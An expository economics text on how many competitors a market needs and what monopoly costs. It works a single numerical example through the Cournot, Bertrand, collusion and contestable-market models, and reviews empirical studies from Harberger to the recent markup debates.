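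Turchet also describes a 1980 critique of Shitovitz by Okuno and co-authors. In their model, traders choose their offers separately instead of forming coalitions, and large traders gain from their market power even in a case where Shitovitz's theorem implies that they cannot. Whether a market with several large traders reaches competitive prices therefore depends on how those traders deal with one another as well as on how many there are.

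### The cost of forming a coalition

The theory of the core assumes that traders can organize coalitions without expense or effort. But with 14 traders of each type, the 27 who could block a share of 0.49 would gain about 0.0007 in total, and they would have to find the right group among about 268 million possible coalitions.

Suppose that joining a coalition lowers each member's utility by 0.01, or 2% of what she would get under competition. Nobody will block a share of 0.4, however many traders there are, because even the best coalition would gain slightly less than 0.01 per member before this loss. The B traders can keep getting 50% more than the A traders indefinitely. More traders make better-balanced coalitions possible but do not remove the loss from joining one.

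The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a related complaint in 1974, quoted in HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*. He called the continuum model "fanciful" but hoped it might lead to theories that include society's real barriers to forming coalitions.

The core also leaves out how long bargaining takes and whether it ever stops. *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"* (Nakano, 2026) argues that the limit theorem captures only part of Edgeworth's view. Edgeworth thought of competition as continual recontracting, and in an 1897 article he described rival sellers whose prices keep cycling instead of settling.

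### Coalitions and cartels

Edgeworth set four conditions for a "perfect field" of competition. One is that no group of dealers has agreed that none of them will recontract without the consent of all, which rules out cartels.

This is hard to reconcile with the free formation of coalitions. If 14 A traders and 13 B traders can get together and leave a deal, the 14 A traders could presumably also agree to bargain as one. Under the definition of the core, such an agreement does not block a deal, because a group can block only if its members would do better by trading among themselves. A cartel profits by getting better terms from outsiders. The A traders own no y, so if they traded only with each other, their utility would be zero.

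If ten A traders bound themselves to act as one, they would be in the same position as the single A trader who owned ten units, and the upper limit of the core would again rise from 0.513 to 1. Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze proposed interpreting large traders as "syndicates" of this kind.

Suppose the cartel demands a share of 0.6. One of its members could secretly leave and trade with two B traders. The three would have a utility of √2 ≈ 1.414 to share, compared with 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4 under the cartel's terms. The cartel will therefore hold only if something prevents its members from leaving.

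Bargaining converges on the competitive price only if traders can make binding agreements to leave a deal together, but not to stay together and hold out for more. A legal system that enforces ordinary contracts but not cartel agreements comes close to meeting this requirement. Sellers can still keep a cartel together in other ways, such as by punishing anyone who leaves.

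## How many competitors are enough

Edgeworth's traders can abandon a deal and make a better one among themselves, but shoppers usually just look at the price and decide whether to buy. Most models of markets with few sellers therefore treat buyers as passive and predict what each firm will do given what its rivals do. Depending on the assumptions, two firms can be enough to bring the price down to cost, or sixteen can charge as much as one.

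### Firms that choose quantities

Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1838. Each firm decides how much to make without knowing what the others have chosen, and the price then settles at the level where buyers purchase everything the firms make. In equilibrium, which economists now call a Nash equilibrium, no firm could earn more by changing only its own quantity.

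In the running example, price = 100 − total quantity, and each unit costs 20 to make. If a firm makes x units and its rivals make Y units between them, its profit is

(80 − Y − x) × x,

which is largest when x = (80 − Y)/2. With n identical firms, Y = (n − 1)x, so each firm makes 80/(n + 1) units and the price is

20 + 80/(n + 1).

Total output is also 80/(n + 1) below the competitive level of 80. The deadweight loss is therefore a triangle with two sides of that length, and it equals 1/(n + 1)² of the maximum surplus of 3,200.

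| Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Deadweight loss | Share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 25% |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 356 | 11% |
| 4 | 36 | 256 | 128 | 4% |
| 9 | 28 | 64 | 32 | 1% |

Two firms produce more than a monopolist because each ignores the harm it does to the other. Suppose each starts with 20 units, for a total equal to the monopoly output of 40. One extra unit lowers the price from 60 to 59. The firm that sells it earns 39 on it after production costs and loses 20 on its existing sales, for a net gain of 19. Its rival loses 20. A monopolist would bear both losses, which exceed the gain of 39, so it would stop at 40 units.

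With nine firms, the waste has almost disappeared, but the price is still 40% above cost. Consumers get 608 less than under perfect competition, and 576 of that goes to the firms. Nine competitors may therefore be enough if the only concern is efficiency, but too few if it matters how much consumers get.

### Firms that choose prices

In the model named after Joseph Bertrand, who criticized Cournot's model in 1883, firms set prices and then make whatever buyers order. If two firms with identical products and a cost of 20 per unit both charge 60, they sell 20 units each and each earn a profit of 800. By charging 59.99, either could take all 40 sales and earn nearly 1,600. Each firm has the same incentive to undercut the other at any price above 20, so both end up charging 20, which is the perfectly competitive price even though there are only two firms.

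Actual prices often don't collapse this way, even when buyers can compare them easily. CORE Econ cites a price comparison site where British online retailers offered the board game Monopoly in May 2022 for £20.59 to £37.20, including delivery.

Bertrand's result also requires each firm to be able to serve the whole market. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, studied two firms that build capacity, see each other's capacity, and then set prices. Buyers go to the cheaper firm until it sells out. Under fairly mild assumptions about demand and costs, the only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's.

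Suppose capacity costs 20 a unit and production then costs nothing. If each firm builds 26.7 units, both charge 46.7 and sell everything. Neither firm gains by undercutting the other, because it already sells all it can produce, and a higher price would drive away too many buyers.

If each firm builds 40 units instead, they can supply the whole competitive quantity, but a price of 20 does not last. A firm that raised its price to 30 would still sell 30 units, since its rival cannot serve more than 40 buyers, and would take in 900 instead of 800. In equilibrium, both firms vary their prices unpredictably between 22.5 and 30, much like the constantly changing prices that Edgeworth described in 1897. Each firm takes in 900 on average and spends 800 on capacity, so its profit is 100, far below the 711 it would earn if both had built less.

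Kreps and Scheinkman acknowledge that their result depends on which buyers get the cheaper units when a firm sells out. They do not claim to describe any important industry. They think it is "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on the details of the market, such as whether firms commit to an output before or after they learn what buyers want.

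Differences between products also weaken price competition. Imagine two cafés at opposite ends of a street, with 100 customers spread evenly along it who each buy one coffee. A coffee costs 20 to make, and customers dislike walking the length of the street as much as paying an extra 10. Both cafés will charge 30. At that price each has 50 customers and makes a profit of 500. If one charged 29, it would attract only five more customers and its profit would be 55 × 9 = 495. If customers minded the walk half as much, both would charge 25.

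Weretka (2005), in *Endogenous Market Power*, measures a trader's market power by how far the price would have to rise for everyone else to make up for that trader selling less, so he doesn't have to choose between Cournot and Bertrand. If rivals can expand at nearly constant cost, a small rise is enough, and the trader has little market power. An industry with very few firms can therefore be fairly competitive in his model.

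### When the same firms meet again

If the café owner cuts her price today, her competitor can do the same tomorrow. When firms expect their rivals to respond this way, they can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which is called tacit collusion.

Suppose n firms with identical products all charge 60 and share the monopoly profit of 1,600. Each firm keeps charging 60 as long as the others do, but if anyone undercuts, they all charge 20 from then on. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. A firm that cooperates gets 1,600/n every period, and a firm that undercuts gets almost 1,600 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is worthwhile if

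(1,600/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,600, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Profit per period from cooperating | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.9 |

More firms make collusion harder because each one has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the whole market. But the condition for collusion is easy to meet. If a period is a year, a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%. If firms can change their prices every week and the interest rate is 10% a year, δ is about 0.998, and as many as 546 firms could hold the monopoly price.

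This calculation assumes that everybody notices a price cut within a week. If a firm could give secret discounts for a year before its rivals found out, the limit would fall from 546 firms to 11. The chance that the market will disappear also lowers δ. If the firms knew exactly when the market would end, they could not sustain collusion. No firm would have a reason to cooperate in the last period, so none would have a reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start.

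Even very patient firms may not collude. They could equally well settle on 20 or any other price up to 60, and they may struggle to choose the same one without talking. A high price may also attract new firms.

If firms could sign binding agreements, they would not have to worry about cheating, but they might not want to sign. Selten (1973) analysed this problem in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, using Cournot's assumptions about demand and costs. Each firm first decides whether to negotiate. Those that do can then agree to binding limits on their output, and finally all the firms choose how much to make.

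In the running example, a cartel of all n firms would produce 40 units and earn each member 1,600/n. If one firm stayed out and the others still produced 40 units, it would produce 20, the price would fall to 40, and the outsider would earn 400. With four firms, each member of the full cartel also earns 400, so no firm gains by staying out. With five, each member earns only 320, so each firm would gain by staying out while the other four restrict their output.

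In a paper subtitled "where 4 are few and 6 are many", Selten found that a cartel always forms with two to four firms, about 22% of the time with five, and only about 1% of the time with six. In his model, a firm can profit by staying out of the cartel because the members still restrict their output. But far more firms can collude in the repeated game, because they all cut their prices when one defects.

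### Evidence from towns

In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), Bresnahan and Reiss studied 202 small American towns, typically county seats in the West. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people, so residents had few other places to shop. Bresnahan and Reiss used telephone books and trade information to count the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in each town.

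They had no data on costs, so they inferred the strength of competition from population. Suppose it takes 2,000 people to support one dentist. If a second dentist had no effect on prices, a town of 4,000 could support two. If two dentists can survive only in towns of at least 6,000, each needs 3,000 people, 1.5 times as many as a single dentist needs, which suggests that competition has reduced what they earn per customer.

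The table gives this factor for each additional firm, from estimates in which all the firms in a trade have the same fixed costs.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Tire dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

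Except among plumbers, most of the change comes with the second and third firms. But a factor near 1 shows only that another firm makes little difference, since a cartel that admitted every newcomer and kept its price the same would also produce a factor of 1.

Bresnahan and Reiss collected prices from tire dealers by telephone in the winter of 1990. After they adjusted for quality and local wages, prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. In the large market around San Jose, they were another 20% lower. Prices in the small towns levelled off once there were three dealers, but they remained well above the price in a market with many sellers.

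The population estimates have other weaknesses. Later entrants may need more customers because their costs are higher, and Bresnahan and Reiss found signs of this in every trade except plumbing. Some towns may also be unusually profitable for reasons researchers cannot see. These towns attract more firms, which makes it look as though firms do well despite having many competitors. In *Panel Data Reduces Bias in Entry Models*, Collard-Wexler used records of concrete producers from 1976 to 1999 to control for lasting differences between markets, which doubled the estimated effect of competition.

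Car dealers were an exception to the usual pattern. Bresnahan and Reiss (1990), in *Entry in Monopoly Market*, found that a second dealer in an isolated town did not reduce margins much. In the later study, the fourth dealer needed an unusually large increase in population. This was typically the town's second General Motors dealer, and so the first to compete with a dealer selling the same company's cars.

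### Evidence from laboratories

Experimenters can set the costs and demand. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Some pairs colluded, while groups of three tended to produce the Cournot quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Cournot quantity or more.

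Other experiments broadly agree. According to the survey in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one found that when subjects could not communicate, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and again from four to two. Another found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

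These results might reflect how short most experiments are. In one much longer experiment, subjects competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods but slowly drifted towards collusion over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and found the same drift with two firms. No group of four firms became permanently collusive, and their average output always stayed above the Cournot level.

The four firms in the laboratory probably failed to collude because strangers who cannot talk have trouble coordinating, rather than because they were impatient. By the same reasoning as before, four firms that choose quantities could sustain the monopoly output if they valued the next period at least 61% as much as the current one. Real firms can talk, even where the law forbids it, so four competitors may be less safe outside the laboratory.

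### When free entry brings too many firms

Suppose that entering the market in the running example costs 100, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves. Under Cournot competition, firms keep entering until there are seven, each earning exactly 100 before the entry cost. But total surplus after subtracting entry costs is greatest with three firms, at 2,700, compared with 2,450 with seven.

When a fourth firm enters, it makes 16 units, but the other three each cut their output from 20 to 16, so total output rises by only 4. The newcomer earns 256 and pays 100, so it gains 156 by entering. Consumers gain 248, but the other three firms lose 432 between them, so total surplus falls by 28.

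Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, identified this effect, known as business stealing, as the reason markets for identical products tend to attract too many firms. They also considered how product variety changes the result. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, which estimated the loss from free entry in 135 American metropolitan markets, notes that greater variety or lower prices can offset business stealing. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, found that too few firms enter when a new firm leads the existing ones to produce more instead of less.

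Consumers would not want the government to keep the fourth firm out. They get a surplus of 2,450 with seven firms, compared with 1,800 with three.

The number of firms that enter also depends on how they expect to compete. Under Bertrand competition, a second firm would drive the price down to 20 and never recover its entry cost of 100, so it stays out and the first firm charges 60. If firms expect to collude at 60, they keep entering until sixteen of them share the profit of 1,600.

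| Competition after entry | Firms | Price | Total surplus after entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand | 1 | 60 | 2,300 |
| Cournot | 7 | 30 | 2,450 |
| Collusion at the monopoly price | 16 | 60 | 800 |

No single number of competitors is enough for all three kinds of competition. The market with sixteen firms has the most sellers but the lowest surplus, because the firms charge the same price as a monopolist and spend all their profit on entering.

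## What monopoly costs

The monopoly in the running example wasted 800 of a possible surplus of 3,200 and moved another 1,600 from consumers to the firm. Estimates of such waste in the United States range from less than a tenth of 1% of national income to about 13% of what corporations produce, and most of the gap comes from differences in assumptions rather than data.

### Harberger's triangle

Deadweight loss is roughly a triangle, with an area of half the overcharge times the lost sales. The overcharge is the margin times the price. The lost sales depend on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price fell all the way to marginal cost, it would fall by a fraction equal to the margin, so sales would rise by elasticity × margin × quantity. Multiplying these together gives

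loss = ½ × elasticity × margin² × revenue.

At the monopolist's price of 60, the elasticity is 1.5, the margin is 40/60 = 2/3 and revenue is 2,400. The formula gives ½ × 1.5 × 4/9 × 2,400 = 800, as before. It is exact here because demand is a straight line, but it is an approximation when demand is curved.

The margin appears squared because a higher price drives away more buyers, and the additional buyers it drives away valued the good further above its cost. The table shows the running example at several prices.

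| Price | Margin | Transfer to the firm | Deadweight loss | Loss as a share of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9% | 156 | 2 | 1% |
| 30 | 33% | 700 | 50 | 7% |
| 40 | 50% | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |
| 60 | 67% | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |

At a price of 22, only two buyers go without, and they would have paid barely more than the good costs to produce. Society therefore loses almost nothing, although the remaining buyers hand over 156.

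### A tenth of one per cent

Harberger, in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted in 2009), applied this reasoning to American manufacturing. He used profit rates for 73 industries, averaged over 1924 to 1928, when prices were stable enough for companies' accounts to show the value of their capital fairly accurately. He assumed constant unit costs, which implied that an industry earning more than the average return on capital was charging too much and producing too little. He set the elasticity at 1 for every industry.

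Suppose an industry has $10 million in capital and earns 20% on it when the average return is 10%. Its excess profit is $1 million. If its sales are $20 million, its price is about 5% too high, and the formula gives a loss of ½ × 0.05² × $20 million = $25,000, or one-fortieth of the excess profit.

Harberger added up these losses, scaled them to the whole of manufacturing, and got $59 million, less than a tenth of 1% of national income. Removing patents and goodwill from the value of firms' capital raised the total to $81 million. He then assumed that monopoly accounted for no more than a third of manufacturing profits, and assigned that third to the most profitable industries to make the loss as large as possible. This gave a loss of a thirteenth of 1%, or about $1.40 per person at the prices of the early 1950s. He wrote that he was "amazed at this result". He left out the transfer from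 consumers to owners.

Other early studies of monopoly and tariffs also found tiny losses. Robert Mundell warned in 1962 that unless someone re-examined the tools behind these studies, people would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important". Gordon Tullock quoted the remark at the start of *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008), where he argued that the triangle did not capture the full loss.

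### The cost of winning a monopoly

Tullock pointed out that a firm will spend money to get a transfer as large as the monopolist's 1,600. Economists had treated that transfer as costless to society, since one person's loss was another's gain. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to get rid of its competitors. It will do so, and its accounts will then show a profit of only $1. A researcher who used such accounts, as Harberger did, would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered.

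Theft works the same way. It only moves property from one person to another, but burglars spend time on burglary and householders buy locks. Three journals rejected Tullock's paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently and named it "rent-seeking" in 1974.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, considered the extreme case in which anyone can compete to become the monopolist. Firms then keep spending until the expected profit is gone. If ten firms each have an equal chance at a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000. The winner looks very profitable, but the ten together have spent the full $1 million. Most of this spending is hard to observe because the losers did it.

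In the running example, firms would spend the whole 1,600, and the social cost would rise from 800 to 2,400, equal to consumers' entire loss. The outcome is even worse when the monopolist charges each buyer a separate price. This causes no deadweight loss, but firms would spend up to 3,200 to take the monopolist's place, which would leave no surplus for anybody.

Posner's reasoning makes Harberger's estimate much larger. With an average overcharge of about 6% and an elasticity of 1, the triangle is 3% of the transfer. If the triangle is 0.1% of national output, the transfer is about 3.3%, for a total of 3.4%. Posner did not trust this figure because, on his own theory, one cannot infer from profit rates how far a monopolist has raised its price.

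The share of the transfer that firms waste depends on how they compete for it. In a model that Tullock published in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two firms competing for a prize of 1,600 would spend 400 each, wasting half of it, and ten firms would waste 90%. If a government auctions the monopoly, the winning bid is itself a transfer, and Posner recommended auctioning television licences for this reason. Bribes are transfers too, but he expected people to spend real resources to become officials who can collect them.

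Some of the spending benefits consumers. When American regulators kept air fares high, the airlines competed for passengers by improving their service until the extra cost used up the profit. Passengers valued the better service, but Posner argued that they valued it at less than it cost. If they had valued it more, he reasoned, airlines would have offered it without the high fares.

The same argument bears on inequality. William Comanor and Robert Smiley had attributed much of the concentration of American wealth to monopoly profits. Posner replied that shareholders do not keep those profits, because firms spend them competing to become the monopolist. The two effects cannot both operate in full, because owners cannot leave their heirs any part of the 1,600 that was spent this way.

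### Firms that choose their own margins

Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, objected to Harberger's elasticity of 1. A monopolist facing that elasticity would raise its price, since its revenue would stay the same while it made fewer units and saved the cost of making them. It would stop only at a price where the elasticity equals one divided by the margin. The running example satisfies this rule, because 1.5 is one divided by 2/3. Putting the rule into Harberger's formula cancels one of the two margins:

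loss = ½ × margin × revenue = half of profit.

A small margin does not necessarily mean a negligible loss. If a firm can charge only 10% above its costs before customers leave, those customers must be very sensitive to price, so even a small overcharge drives many of them away.

Applied to General Motors' profits for 1963 to 1966, a Harberger-style formula gives a loss from monopoly of $123 million a year. Estimating the loss as half of the company's excess profit gives $1,061 million a year.

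Cowling and Mueller also used data on individual firms instead of industry averages. Suppose an industry has two equally large firms, one with a margin of 20% and one with none. With an elasticity of 1, the first firm's loss is 2% of its revenue, or 1% of the industry's. Using the industry's average margin of 10% gives a loss of only 0.5% of industry revenue. This correction is much of the reason their most Harberger-like estimate was four times as large as his.

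For 734 large American companies, they then added the costs that Tullock and Posner had identified.

| What counts as a cost | Share of corporate output |
|---|---|
| Half of excess profit | 4.0% |
| The same, treating advertising as part of profit | 6.5% |
| Adding all advertising as waste | 12.3% |
| Adding after-tax excess profit, as a proxy for rivals' spending | 13.1% |

Cowling and Mueller's estimates rise most when they count all advertising as waste, which they acknowledge is an extreme view. Counting it this way puts AT&T second on their list, with a loss of about $1 billion a year, even though the company earned no excess profit. For Britain, where firms advertised less, the estimates ran from 3.9% to 7.2%.

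Even the 4% overstates what a country would gain by abolishing market power everywhere. If General Motors alone cut its prices, it would attract many buyers from Ford. If both cut their prices, far fewer people would switch, and total car sales would rise by much less than the two separate estimates suggest. Harberger chose his low elasticity partly for this reason. The true loss for the whole economy probably lies between the result of his formula and half of profit, depending on how many of the lost sales went to a close rival.

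### Slack

The estimates above all assume that a monopolist produces as cheaply as a competitive firm would. Leibenstein doubted this in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). He calculated that if a third of industries were monopolized, a rise of only 0.3% in their costs from lack of competitive pressure would do as much damage as the deadweight-loss triangles.

Leibenstein's evidence suggested much larger effects. For years, one of two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. New managers then began to improve the worse one with the same staff. Advisers from the International Labour Organization often cut factories' costs by more than 25% by reorganizing the work, without new machines. Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown these cases to be typical. Most of them also do not compare a monopoly with a competitive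 firm.

In the running example, suppose slack raises the monopolist's cost from 20 to 24. It will charge 62 and sell 38 units, and total surplus will fall from 2,400 to 2,166. Profit will fall from 1,600 to 1,444. Tullock found the theory unconvincing because of this lost profit, since an owner can spend an extra dollar of profit whether or not she has competitors. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes George Stigler as the leading figure among Leibenstein's critics, who defended the assumption that firms minimize their costs. Their argument is strongest for a firm run by its owner. A salaried manager may prefer an easier job to a profit that goes to shareholders, although the easier job also has some value to the manager.

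Later studies of single industries support Leibenstein. James Schmitz gathered several of them in the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*. In a passage quoted on the blog antidismal (2012), he reports that productivity soared at each factory as monopoly ended, often doubling within a few years. The workers and machines were largely in place, so competition must have changed how the factories used them. A handful of cases is too few to show how many other monopolies could improve as much.

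### Have markups risen?

The question became urgent again when *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup in the United States rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61, equivalent to an increase in margins from 17% to 38%. With an elasticity of 1, the loss under Harberger's formula would rise from 1.5% of revenue to 7.2%. The median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because firms with already high markups raised them further and gained a larger share of sales.

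Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so De Loecker and his co-authors inferred them from production data. If 1% more of some input, such as materials, raises output by θ%, then 1% more output requires 1/θ% more of the input. A firm that buys its inputs as cheaply as it can therefore has

markup = θ × revenue / spending on the input.

The monopolist in the running example spends 800 on inputs and takes in 2,400. Its cost per unit is constant, so θ = 1 and the formula gives a markup of 3, which matches the ratio of its price, 60, to its unit cost, 20. The formula requires the right θ and the right measure of spending, but no information about demand.

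James Traina objected that the estimates measured spending by the cost of goods sold, an accounting category that leaves out most marketing and management. Firms now spend more on both than they used to. If some of that spending is needed to sell an additional unit, the formula understates marginal cost by a growing amount. Traina found that most of the increase in markups disappears when this spending is included. De Loecker and his co-authors treat much of it as overhead and report that markups rose by more than overhead did.

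Susanto Basu argued in 2019 that markups as high as those estimated from company data are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Profits give one way to check. De Loecker and his co-authors put the average profit rate at 8% of sales, so average cost is 92% of the price. A markup of 1.61 means marginal cost is only 62% of the price. The typical dollar of sales would then come from a firm whose average cost is almost 50% above its marginal cost, compared with 20% in 1980. Software companies fit that description, but it is hard to believe of the economy as a whole.

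Steve Bond and his co-authors identified a deeper problem in 2021. Researchers usually observe a firm's revenue, not how many units it sold, so they may estimate how much 1% more input raises revenue rather than output. For the monopolist in the example, 1% more output raises revenue by only a third of 1%, because the price falls. Using 1/3 in place of θ gives 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is the markup of a perfectly competitive firm. The result is 1 for every firm that maximizes profit, because such a firm buys inputs until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of revenue. When researchers using revenue data get an answer other than 1, something besides market power must be producing it.

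The latest dispute is about the data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original result depended on unreported restrictions that dropped 27% of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rose less until late in the period, and finance and insurance firms accounted for almost all of the increase. The original team had already responded to the 2025 version of the comment, and Benkard and his co-authors wrote a rejoinder.

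Baker and Scott Morton still think market power has grown, because several methods with different weaknesses all show an increase. But the weaknesses of this method are serious enough that the 61% figure should not be the basis for estimating what monopoly costs.

In *Rising Market Power*, Miller instead looks at studies of single industries, which can use details about particular products and their buyers. The results vary by industry. Paul Grieco and his co-authors found that car makers' margins fell over several decades. Hendrik Döpper and his co-authors found that markups on packaged consumer goods rose, mainly because production costs fell and prices did not fall with them.

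A firm's markup can rise without anyone being worse off. If the firm spends more on automation, for example, its fixed costs rise and its marginal cost falls, so its markup may go up. Truth on the Market (2023), an economics blog, points out that this would produce the pattern that De Loecker and his co-authors reported.

### Unequal markups

Unequal markups distort people's choices between products, as they did when coffee became cheap and tea did not. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimated in 2020 that removing this distortion would raise American productivity by about 15%, well over a hundred times Harberger's figure. They compared firms instead of industries, assumed customers could switch readily between similar firms, and traced how a markup on steel, for example, raises the price of everything made with it.

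Chris Edmond, Virgiliu Midrigan and Daniel Yi Xu (2023) found that the costs of markups can be large. In their model, the average markup causes much of the harm because it acts like a tax on everything people buy, which discourages work and investment. Differences in markups between firms account for most of the rest, and having too many or too few firms does little harm.

The results of both studies depend on how large and how unequal markups are. If the true margins are half as large as the estimates, the loss from misallocation falls by roughly three quarters, because it varies with the square of the margin. This is also why Harberger's estimate was so small. A cost of several per cent of output is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has measured it reliably.

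### Innovation

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that new products and methods improve people's lives in the long run, and that a firm may need the prospect of monopoly profit to pay for them. In his view, economists who worry about the deadweight loss from monopoly pricing are looking at the wrong kind of competition. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a firm that already has a monopoly has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does.

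In the running example, suppose again that research would cut the cost per unit from 20 to 10. The monopolist's profit would rise from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. A competitive firm that patented the same invention could charge just under 20, take the whole market of 80 units and earn about 800. If the research costs 600, the competitive firm will do it and the monopolist will not, because most of the monopolist's profit afterwards would replace profit it already had.

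But if rivals could copy the invention at once, the price would fall to 10 and the competitive firm would earn nothing. It would not do the research however little it cost, while the monopolist would pay up to 425. Arrow's argument therefore depends on inventors having good protection from copying, and Schumpeter's is strongest without that protection.

In this example, a monopoly would have to cut its cost from 20 to about 7.6 to make up for its deadweight loss, assuming competitive firms' costs would have stayed at 20. Even at zero cost, the monopolist would charge 50 and leave consumers a surplus of only 1,250.

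The case for monopoly is much stronger when the product would not otherwise exist. Suppose that developing the good costs 1,200 and anyone could copy it. No competitive firm would develop it, but a firm with a patent would, making 400 after paying for the research, and consumers would gain 800. The patent causes a deadweight loss of 800 only when compared with a world in which the good already exists and sells for 20, which was never an available alternative.

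The evidence on which effect dominates is mixed. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors found in 2005 that British industries with moderate competition produced more patents than those with very little or a great deal. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found that more competition was associated with slightly less patenting. Neither result supports a general rule that monopoly encourages enough innovation to justify the harm it does. A patent rewards a firm for something it has already invented, whereas a firm whose monopoly is protected by a tariff or lobbying collects the same 1,600 whether or not it invents anything.

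## When the threat of entry replaces actual competitors

A firm behind a high tariff can charge 60 because nobody else can sell to its customers. If outsiders could enter the market immediately and leave without loss, even a firm with no actual rivals might have to charge much less. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig turned this idea into the theory of contestable markets, which they set out in a 1982 book.

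*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without cost. Free entry means that a newcomer can use the same methods as the existing firm and that buyers think just as well of its product, though the newcomer may have to spend a great deal to enter. Leaving without cost means that it gets its money back, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment.

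### Hit-and-run entry

Suppose that making the good in the running example requires a machine that costs 700 a year to hire. Any firm can hire one, return it at any time and pay only for the days it used. The 700 is therefore a fixed cost but not a sunk cost. Each unit still costs another 20 to make, and demand is still price = 100 − quantity, with quantity now measured per year.

A single firm with no fear of entry would charge 60 as before, and its profit would be 1,600 − 700 = 900 a year. With costless entry, it could not keep that profit:

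1. A newcomer hires a second machine and charges 59. All the buyers switch to it, so it sells at a rate of 41 units a year and earns 39 × 41 − 700 = 899 a year.
2. If the first firm responds with a lower price, the newcomer returns its machine and keeps what it has earned so far. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry.
3. The same thing can happen at any price that leaves the first firm a profit. To keep its customers, it has to charge no more than its average cost.

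Average cost is 20 + 700/quantity, so the price has to satisfy

(price − 20) × (100 − price) = 700.

A price of 30 just covers the firm's costs, because the firm earns 10 over production costs on each of 70 units, and the machine costs 700. A price of 90 would also cover them, but a newcomer could profitably undercut it. A price is sustainable if the firm covers its costs and no newcomer could gain by undercutting it. Here 30 is the only sustainable price. A newcomer that charged 29 would sell 71 units and make 639 over its production costs, which would not pay for the machine.

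| | One firm, no threat of entry | Two Cournot firms | One firm, costless entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 46.7 | 30 |
| Quantity | 40 | 53.3 | 70 |
| Machines hired | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 1,422 | 2,450 |
| Total profit | 900 | 22 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 1,700 | 1,444 | 2,450 |

The threat of a second firm does more good here than an actual second firm. Two Cournot competitors lower the price, but they also pay for two machines when one would be enough. The perfectly competitive price of 20 would raise total surplus only to 2,500, and the firm would lose 700 by charging it.

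The threat of entry also limits how inefficient the firm can become. If the firm let its unit cost rise from 20 to 24, it would need to charge about 34.7 to break even, and a newcomer with a unit cost of 20 could undercut it.

Baumol showed that when a contestable market has at least two sellers, the price has to fall to marginal cost. With two firms, a newcomer can charge slightly less, take all of one firm's customers and a few of the other's, and so sell a little more than the firm it copies. Those extra sales are profitable as long as the price is above marginal cost. A newcomer facing a lone firm can't do this, because it can sell an extra unit only by lowering the price for everybody. Two firms can last in such a market only if average cost stops falling at an output well below what the whole market buys, and in the running example it never stops falling.

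### What the argument requires

The argument holds only if newcomers can produce as cheaply and as well as the existing firm, have no sunk costs, and can enter and sell before the existing firm can change its price.

A patent breaks the first condition, as does know-how that takes years to acquire. The second is hard to meet because almost every investment is partly sunk. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, pointed out that an airline can resell a plane but not the advertising that won its passengers or the work of planning its routes. An efficient firm will also often choose to sink costs, because equipment built for one job is usually cheaper to run than equipment that the firm can easily move or convert to another use.

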